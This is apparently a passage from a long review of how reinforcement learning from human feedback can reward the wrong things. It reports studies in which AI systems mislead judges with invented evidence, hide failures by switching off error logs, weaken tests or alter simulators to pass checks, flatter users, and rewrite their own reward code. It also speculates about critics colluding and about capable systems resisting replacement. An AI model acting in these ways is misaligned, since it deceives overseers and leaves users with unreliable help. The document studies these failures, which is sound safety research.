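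MONA would have a drawback even with a perfect approver. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be unlikely to find AlphaGo's Move 37, since human experts didn't see the move's value beforehand. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where people can usually notice reward hacking and correct it. As systems improve, the case for using MONA gets stronger, but so does the temptation not to use it. Marklund and colleagues write that a designer with a consequentialist objective could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

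### Goals written in English

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a machine can pursue goals in the world with little risk of perverse instantiation if people write the goals in ordinary language. A *language agent* is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and stores its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in a file. Researchers filled a simulated town called Smallville with such agents. Each had a written life story, recorded its experiences, and used the language model to plan its next day.

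Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with a machine from an older experiment on stacking Lego bricks. The engineers wanted the machine to put a red brick on top of a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. It learned to flip the red brick upside down instead. With a language agent, the engineers could have written "put the red brick on the blue one", and the language model would have interpreted this as they intended. Someone who wrote "make us smile" would probably get a plan involving jokes. If the plan involved nerve toxins instead, anyone could see that by reading the file containing the plan.

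"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" (2023) argues that language agents, programs built around models like GPT-4, should lower the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI roughly tenfold. It starts from an estimate by Carlsmith that implies about a 10% chance of such a catastrophe once general AI exists. Writing an agent's goals in ordinary language does seem to be an improvement on the method of Bostrom's programmer, who had to define happiness in terms of memory registers. But goals written in a file affect the world only through the network that reads them. If developers later train the network itself to succeed at long tasks, it may acquire habits that aren't described in the file.

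One reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forum post asked about attacks on the underlying model. Christiano had worried about such attacks in a similar design and could prevent them only by accepting significant drawbacks. Goldstein hasn't treated the matter as closed. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) say that language models don't have the arbitrary goals described in the classic arguments but pose other dangers.

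### From single replies to long tasks

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues described language models as increasingly trained with multi-step reinforcement learning. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues expected "the advent of long running agents" to make overoptimisation worse. But their formulas, like most RLHF theory, still score a single reply to a single prompt. Developers don't publish how much of their training is on single replies and how much is on multi-step tasks, so we know less about the size of the shift than about its direction.

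A coding agent might take 200 actions and receive one score at the end, based on whether the program works. Training then reinforces an edit at step 3 that helps raise the final score, even if the edit did so by weakening a test. The agent's world may be only a folder of files, but its reward depends on how it leaves that folder. For this kind of training, we can't defend the system by pointing out that its episodes end with a reply.

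Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent agent would be much safer, because it would struggle to get a single change accepted.

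They argue that this is a general problem. If an agent is capable enough and pursues a fixed consequentialist objective, then the designer can avoid catastrophe only by putting an enormous amount of information into that objective. Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

The left side measures how much the proxy reward reveals about the designer's true preferences. On the right, *p* is the best chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *V*† is the lowest value that counts as safe, and *v* is roughly the value we could expect if the agent optimised an arbitrary goal. Bern(*V*†) is a coin that lands heads with probability *V*†, and the last term measures how different two such coins are.

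For example, let *V*† be 0.5, *v* be 0.01 and *p* be one in a billion. The coins differ by 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT could have supplied at most about 1.2 million bits, at one bit per pair. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, and whatever a reward model has learned about human preferences from reading also counts toward the theorem's total.

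Marklund and colleagues propose a much larger number. They define an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe, and suggest that specifying one safe record might take terabytes. Any given record is probably unattainable, so the designer might have to specify millions or billions of alternatives. But this theorem, like the one by Aouad and colleagues, leaves out generalisation from one case to another. Someone who knows that blackouts are bad can reject a vast number of records at once. In a second version of the theorem, the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the designer may still need just as many alternatives, which is plausible, but real learners also generalise between groups.

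They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information can do some good if the agent optimises it gently enough. The KL penalty in RLHF is one way to keep the optimisation gentle.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), if a score is never wrong by more than ε for any policy, the highest-scoring policy is at most 2ε worse than the best one, but accuracy on tested cases gives no such guarantee. The paper adds that a faulty objective isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. In the grid example, someone would also have to let the agent change both the safety limits and the simulator, and everyone reviewing its work would have to miss what it had done.

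The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses whatever policy maximises the proxy, which Turner disputes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then freeze the model, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. They leave open whether such a model might still act as if it were. Their other proposed remedy is to keep updating the objective as the agent works, much as Hibbard proposed in 2004. In the grid example, an engineer who noticed the loosened limits could change what the agent was rewarded for before the next heatwave.

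## Answers that look right to the people judging them

An engineer can correct a machine only after somebody notices that it has gone wrong. In 2017 a simulated robot hand showed how human judges can miss this. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of RLHF, in which a person watched two short video clips of a robot and picked the one closer to the goal. About 900 of these choices, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

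Another robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it seemed on screen to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for people to judge. Google DeepMind (2020) later used the case to illustrate how inaccurate human feedback can spoil a reward model.

People had approved of the hovering hand, whereas they reject the high-scoring gibberish that researchers have found in reward models when they see it. More comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced the reward model's mistake of scoring hovering as grasping. The robot could learn to hover without any concept of a camera or a judge.

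Approval here plays the role of the smile in the thought experiments. It usually accompanies what people want, but a system can sometimes get approval without giving people what they want.

### Being right and seeming right

Suppose that a judge approves or rejects each answer. The share of answers that win approval is

$$\text{approval} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

where *a* is the share of answers that are correct, *t* is the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and *f* is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that the judge approves.

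Suppose half of a system's answers are correct, and the judge approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge then approves 60% of all answers. If the system makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge approves 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5%. To get the same increase without making wrong answers more convincing, the system would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 81%.

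The training algorithm receives only the judges' approval, so it reinforces both getting better at the task and getting better at seeming right. A system that can easily learn to solve the task may get most of its extra approval by solving it, but one that can't solve it can still learn to sound convincing.

### What the judges missed

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on people. In a reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. With the passage in front of them, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run tests.

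The judges assessed answers to 250 questions in each task, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one built for the task and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple ones.

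| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The judges didn't make less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it.

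After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote programs that were hard to understand, so the judges relied on tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's attempt at the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

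These results are weaker evidence than they look that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. In the reading task, the reward models scored answers without the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was true. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

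Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, giving both models the whole passage and using a newer language model with a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original effect seems fragile. They also found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short.

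They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments, and they don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's figures still show that people approved more wrong answers from the models Wen trained. But those figures are poor evidence about how often normal training has this effect, because the reading model had little chance of learning to be right. It could hardly raise *a* in the formula, so persuasion was almost the only way to raise approval. Real systems may be in the same position on questions that are too hard for them.

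### Judging from a log

Judges can also err because they don't see everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this *partial observability* in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They imagine a judge who uses an incomplete record to estimate how well an assistant did. Training on those estimates with RLHF favours whichever policy looks best in the record.

In one example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver and can then install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The judge sees only a log. The driver alone is worth 1 point and both packages are worth 11, but if the CUDA installation fails, the result is worth −4. The assistant can also switch off error messages so that the log doesn't show a failure. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5, because the user would rather know about it.

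Let the installation work half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, let the judge think there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The judge then values the silent log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. On average, the three policies come out as follows:

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, with error messages on | 3.5 | 3.5 |
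| Tries, with error messages off | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 |

RLHF will teach the assistant to hide its failures. With these values, the judge would prefer honesty only if they were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call hiding failures in this way *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the assistant increases the judge's overestimate of the result in order to look better.

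More suspicion can make an assistant waste effort on looking busy, so it isn't a complete solution. In another example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, but the assistant can turn on a long report that the user doesn't want. Python alone is worth 1 point, Python and NumPy together are worth 6, and a failed installation brings the total to 0. The report subtracts 1 point, and the installation works 90% of the time.

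The judge can't tell a quiet success from an assistant that never tried, so the value of each policy in the judge's eyes depends on trust:

| What the assistant does | True value | To a judge who thinks silence means success 20% of the time | To a judge who thinks so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 5.4 | 1.8 | 4.95 |
| Installs NumPy with the long report | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
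| Stops after Python | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

If the judge is suspicious of a silent log, the assistant learns to produce the report, while a trusting judge teaches it to skip installing NumPy. The quiet installation is the best policy, but it doesn't look best to the judge at any level of trust, because stopping leaves the same silent log without risking a visible error. Lang and colleagues use the term *overjustification* for producing the unwanted report, which gives up real value so that the judge underestimates the work less.

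They prove that if what happened completely determines what the judge sees, any policy that RLHF prefers but that isn't really the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that RLHF passed over. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation.

The proof assumes that the judge doesn't know which policy produced the log. A judge who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give accurate feedback even without looking at the log. Real judges are somewhere in between. After finding a hidden error, for example, a judge will be less trusting of the next log that shows no errors.

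Lang and colleagues also tried accounting for the judge's limited view during training. This found the best policy in three of four small tests where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. The judge was simulated, so they knew exactly what it would believe about every log, which nobody knows about a real person. Even with that knowledge, some feedback would remain ambiguous. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so we can't tell from the judge's choices which it would prefer.

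### Errors that a better reward model will learn

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that faithfully learning human ratings is a problem because people make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Random errors would be easier to deal with. If nine judges each had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, a majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time. But nine people watching the robot hand through the same camera would probably all make the same mistake.

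Suppose judges watch 100 clips, and in five of them the hand only hovers in front of the object but the judges approve. A reward model that has learned "the hand is holding the object" predicts 95 of the judgements correctly, while one that has learned "the hand looks as though it is holding the object from the judges' viewpoint" predicts all 100. Fitting the reward model to human judgements therefore favours the mistaken concept, and a closer fit makes the mistake more likely to remain.

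This is a good argument against expecting larger reward models or more ratings to be enough. But if an error is regular enough for a reward model to learn, it may also be regular enough for people to find and correct. The white lines dealt with a systematic error in judging depth, which was much easier to fix than an unpredictable one would have been.

Rater error alone wouldn't cause the catastrophe Yudkowsky expects, because the system would also have to pursue ratings and be able to act widely in the world.

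Yudkowsky doubts that people could check the output of the powerful systems he has in mind. He argues that if you can foresee every effect of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than people in that field. This is too pessimistic about work that people can check but couldn't produce themselves. OpenAI's researchers needed two hours to write a reward for the backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant than the one trained by people who only picked the better clip. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for something like a new molecular machine, which could do something unexpected once built even if its design looked fine to every expert.

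### Helping the judge

Wen's experiments contain some evidence that judges would do better with more time. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. The full sets of tests for the programming problems also came from people without a time limit, and averaged 34 tests per problem. Judges in the pilot study wrote an average of 2.4. So people could identify many of the wrong answers if somebody paid them to spend longer. Tools alone helped less. The programming judges could run the code, but they still approved nearly half of the wrong programs from the model trained with RLHF.

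AI systems can do some of the checking. A critique model looks for faults in another model's answer and reports them to the judge. In *debate*, one system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge picks the winner. The judge may recognise a flaw when a system points it out, even if they could not find it alone.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate with an AI judge weaker than the system in training, to imitate people supervising a more capable AI. A single model learned both to solve difficult mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. During debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

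Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain over training without debate was small, but the solver also stayed close to its best accuracy as training continued, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

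The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults properly. Kenton and colleagues think that a debate without such restrictions will probably end with the judge being fooled.

The other results they review are mixed too. In another 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues found that debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic persuaded the judge with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate without further training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In older work with human judges, short debates between people didn't significantly improve accuracy on reading questions. Later work found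 that debate helped when skilled people argued the two sides but not when GPT-4 did.

Mathematics also suits debate, because a critic can point to a specific line of a solution and the judge can check it. Faults in a plan to make an office happier are harder to pinpoint. Wang and colleagues warn that a system and its evaluator can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. This is a particular concern when one model is both solver and critic, since it may overlook the same flaw in both roles.

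Yudkowsky's more drastic objection is that he expects sufficiently advanced AIs to make deals with one another, so a critic might let a dangerous design through in return for a share of what it achieves. In Kenton's training, every vote the solver gains is one the critic loses, so the two have nothing to gain by cooperating inside the game. To make a deal, they would have to care about something outside the game and be able to trust each other to keep their word. Debate could be useful well before AIs can make such deals, but its success before then wouldn't tell us whether it would still work afterwards.

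### Which forced smiles would a rater notice?

The smile cases assume that nobody corrects the machine in time. Feedback makes correction much more likely when people can see the failure. Suppose that a system fails on 10% of its tasks and raters can recognise nine in ten of those failures. If training removes every failure they recognise, the failure rate drops to 1%, but raters will find nothing wrong with the failures that remain. They would also see the same improvement if the system had learned to hide some failures instead of avoiding them.

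How easily a rater could catch Bostrom's paralysed faces depends on what the rater sees. If a chatbot suggests paralysing people's faces, the rater reads the suggestion and rejects it. Anyone in the room with a paralysed person would notice within moments. A single photograph might show only a broad smile, but a minute of video would show that the face never moved. Video would fix the problem the same way the white lines did, by giving the rater a better view.

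The tiny smiley faces are harder to see. A rater who receives only a count of smiles will be pleased that it went up, and a photograph of the room won't show molecule-sized objects. But a microscope image would reveal them, as would a critic that checks where the extra smiles came from.

A plan to put a euphoric drug in the office coffee could pass all of these visual checks. The faces would move, the voices would be cheerful, and the people would seem to be enjoying themselves. More video would give the rater more evidence that the plan was working. To find the drug, somebody would have to test the coffee or read an honest record of what the machine had done, and a machine trained on approval would have an incentive to leave the drug out of that record.

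Even raters who would recognise every one of these failures can see them too late. While Yudkowsky's machine is still too weak to do without people, the raters see only good behaviour, and they are right to approve of it. If the machine's first visible failure is to paralyse everybody, the raters will be paralysed too and unable to object.

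## Whether sycophancy is a small perverse instantiation or an ordinary bug

A chatbot can also fail through *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A user can read the whole flattering response and still give it a thumbs-up.

Sycophancy resembles the smile stories. Developers wanted a useful assistant, rewarded signs that people were pleased, and got an assistant that pleases people. This could be a small perverse instantiation, or it could be an ordinary bug that engineers can find and remove, in which case we can learn little from it about superintelligence.

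### Wrong answers, praise and bad plans

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often gave up correct answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along with it, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

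An assistant can also flatter someone by disagreeing with them. A user who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to hear that they didn't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) call it *social sycophancy* when a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also collected statements about harmful actions, including deception and self-harm. When the models took a clear position on these, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

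### Telling the two readings apart

The two readings predict different things:

| Question | If it is a small perverse instantiation | If it is an ordinary bug |
|---|---|---|
| Does sycophancy score well on the training signal? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Does it grow as training optimises the signal harder? | Yes | No consistent pattern |
| Is it there before any feedback training? | No, or much less of it | Quite possibly |
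| Does a local fix remove it? | Only until the system finds another way to please | Yes |
| Does the system choose it as a means to approval? | Yes | No, it is only a habit |

Sycophancy is a perverse instantiation in Bostrom's sense only if the model has the faulty criterion as its final goal, as his AI does. Otherwise, flattery that earns reward is just specification gaming. Such flattery would support the premise that the reward signal ranks the wrong things highly, but not the premise that the system pursues the signal.

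### People often reward it

Sharma and colleagues studied what human ratings encourage, using 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

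Another test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Human judges also preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These figures are close to a worst case, because each false reply was the one a reward model scored highest among 4,096 sycophantic candidates.

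*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human comparisons and found a weaker and less consistent effect. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Human raters therefore favor flattery in some cases but not in all.

Cheng and colleagues showed that people can like a reply that is bad for them. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the AI's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effects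 were larger in an experiment in which 804 people read about made-up conflicts.

The researchers measured intentions right after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. Some of the difference may also come from the other AI making people less sure of themselves. But training on these quality ratings would still have rewarded the AI that left people less willing to reconcile.

### Optimisation can increase it or reduce it

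Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens to a prompt that contains a false belief. Suppose the starting policy agrees with the belief with probability *p*. RLHF reweights each reply by the factor in Lambert's formula, *e* raised to the power *r*/β. Let *m*₁ be the average of this factor over replies that agree with the user, and *m*₀ its average over replies that correct them. The new probability of agreement is

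$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*₁/*m*₀. To use invented numbers, if the policy agrees 20% of the time and the ratio is 3, agreement rises to 43%. If the ratio is one third, it falls to 8%. With a ratio of 3, a policy that agrees in one reply per thousand would rise to only about three per thousand. The reward determines whether agreement rises or falls, but the size of the change also depends on how often the policy agreed with people before training.

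To test whether real reward models score agreeing replies higher than correcting ones, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 of each for many prompts. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated new replies and selected the highest-scoring one. Selecting from a larger number of replies made the answers more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

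This helps to explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. Selecting among up to 32 replies with Claude 2's reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, whereas reinforcement learning increased biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes. Stronger optimisation could also change whether sycophancy rises or falls on a given prompt. The averages *m*₁ and *m*₀ give great weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing replies with extreme scores can outweigh many good corrections.

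### Much of it comes before feedback

If sycophancy were simply a way of exploiting human ratings, models never trained on ratings shouldn't have it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which found that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions after learning only to continue text, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. But a later test of the same kind found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's untuned models.

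Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of their training. These are the average scores for the three models, and higher means more sycophantic:

| What the test measures | Text only | After imitation | After comparisons | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
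| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattering the user in personal matters | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

The preference comparisons added very little. Flattery in personal matters rose sharply when the models learned to imitate good answers, and the most sycophantic datasets all came from that stage. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose most in its last training stage, which used automatic checks instead of human preferences.

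This is good evidence that RLHF isn't the only cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Larger models already trained on human preferences wrote many of the answers that these models imitated, and may have passed on a tendency to flatter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. Using a measure based on the models' internal activity, they also found that the preferred replies in the comparison data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones.

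Yao and colleagues studied 13 versions of open models and distinguished being influenced by a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", from giving up an answer after the user objects. Every untuned model was influenced by such claims, and more so when they came from a professor than from a stranger with a poor record. When the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, the untuned models mostly kept their answers, while every tuned version gave them up more often.

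This seems to contradict the first row of the table, where the untuned models gave up the most answers, but the two studies used different tests. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, including arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." A model that yields to a bad argument may not yield to displeasure.

Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose a model's original answer leads the user's by 1 unit of log-odds, and the user's suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2 units toward the user's answer, so the model changes its answer. If later training raises the initial lead to 5 units, the same 2-unit shift no longer changes the answer. Training after the text-only stage made the models much more confident in their answers, so they could look more independent even if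 suggestions influenced them just as much.

The stage at which sycophancy appears varies between models. In one family that Yao and colleagues tested, models gave in to unsupported objections most after imitation training, and training on comparisons reduced this. In another family, it increased at every stage. Both research groups mainly studied models with three to eight billion parameters, so the balance may differ in the leading chatbots, which are far larger.

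### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has given two accounts of a case in which user feedback did seem to matter. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment and not a controlled experiment, so we can't say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

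Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief may think a reply that endorses it is correct. Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT come from the users who wrote the prompts.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but it didn't require models to be tested for sycophancy before release. It relied on the users' reactions and released the update.

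OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI says this change reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Fixes that work and fixes that move the problem

The change to the system prompt is evidence for the bug reading, since a few lines of text apparently made a large difference without retraining. Other fixes are fairly simple too. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic by adding an opening exchange to each conversation it scored. In that exchange, the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed.

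Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. A penalty of β log(*m*₁/*m*₀) exactly cancels the effect of training on agreement, so a model that agreed 20% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. They proved that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't test the penalty. Other researchers had already found that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy when a reward model picks the best of several replies.

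The penalty needs a detector that can recognise agreement, and a policy trained against that detector may learn to flatter people in ways the detector misses. An assistant could stop saying "you're right" and instead leave out the facts that count against the user. Banning phrases would have the same problem as the programmers' ban on interfering with facial muscles in Bostrom's thought experiment.

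OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But a machine could also meet that target by making people easier to satisfy, as Hibbard admitted about his own version.

### Habit or strategy?

None of these measurements shows that a model flatters people to win approval. The behaviour of the models that Yao and colleagues tested often looked more like a reflex. When the user suggested a different answer after the model had replied, most of the fully trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as readily as low-confidence ones. A model trying to please would have a reason to hold firm with a user who dislikes being humoured, but the experiment gave the models no such reason, so it can't rule out that they were trying to please.

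Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy in different situations has something in common. They measured the difference in a model's internal activity between when it agrees with a user's opinion and when it doesn't, then added this difference to the activity while the model answered other questions. On a 100-point scale, one model's sycophancy rose from 23 to about 50 and another's from about 22 to 42, and both still wrote coherently. The third model's score hardly changed. A shared internal pattern is more than a collection of stock phrases but much less than a goal. The clearest case of a model pursuing its scorer's approval remains the one that Marks and colleagues deliberately trained to exploit reward models' biases.

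Learning to flatter could also lead a model to worse behavior. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with political flattery and moving on to more serious cheating, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the models a chance to rewrite the code that calculated their reward, which no earlier task had taught them to do, and the models did so a small proportion of the time. Training the models not to cheat on the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

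This connects flattery to wireheading, but through several intermediate steps that the researchers chose and rewarded. It doesn't show that a model with only ordinary sycophancy would tamper with anything. In their survey, Wang and colleagues rank sycophancy among the mildest forms of reward hacking and tampering among the most serious. They argue more broadly that a model can move from one to the other by learning that the evaluator is easier to satisfy than the task, and they cite evidence that such behaviour can survive later safety training. That makes it reasonable to treat mild cheating as a warning, though ranking behaviours by seriousness doesn't measure how often models progress from the mild ones to the serious ones.

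### What kind of fault it was

When OpenAI published its second account of the GPT-4o episode, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the episode "an AI personality bug" and compared the account to a good report on a service outage. The comparison is apt because people noticed the fault within days, engineers could measure it, and restoring an earlier version ended it. Some models that haven't trained on anybody's ratings behave similarly, and Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences.

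GPT-4o's training process apparently did what it was built to do, whereas in a service outage something stops working as designed. Users supplied a signal, and training made the model more likely to do whatever raised it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving the responses. If this is a bug, it is in the objective, as it is in the "make us smile" example.

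The disagreement is therefore partly about words. GPT-4o's flattery is good evidence that a signal of human approval can rank things people would reject on reflection above things they want, but poor evidence that a trained system pursues that signal as a goal. The flattery also involved little of the wide-ranging action that Bostrom's argument requires, and people corrected it within a week. "Specification gaming" fits the episode better than "perverse instantiation" or "ordinary bug", though training on ratings probably strengthened a habit the model already had.

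### What the withdrawal can tell us

The withdrawal shows that a company can quickly reverse a bad objective, even after releasing the result to hundreds of millions of people. But users in the trial had liked the new version, so a company that looked only at their ratings would have had no reason to withdraw it. OpenAI later said that it should have paid closer attention to the testers who felt uneasy, and that concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user tests look good.

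OpenAI hadn't required the version it restored to pass a sycophancy test before release either. Restoring it removed the flattery that people had noticed, but nobody had established how much was left. If the same change had been spread over five updates, or if the model had flattered people more skilfully, there might have been no particular day when the problem was obvious. People in Cheng's experiments trusted the sycophantic AI more, so they were unlikely to complain about it.

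A more capable system could make this kind of correction harder in two ways. It might be better at making bad advice sound good, as some of the models in Wen's experiments were, so people would take longer to notice. It might also have a reason to avoid being replaced and a way to prevent it. GPT-4o had no way to stop OpenAI from restoring the old version, so we can't infer from its withdrawal whether people could correct a system that had one.

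## Systems that change people so that they are easier to satisfy

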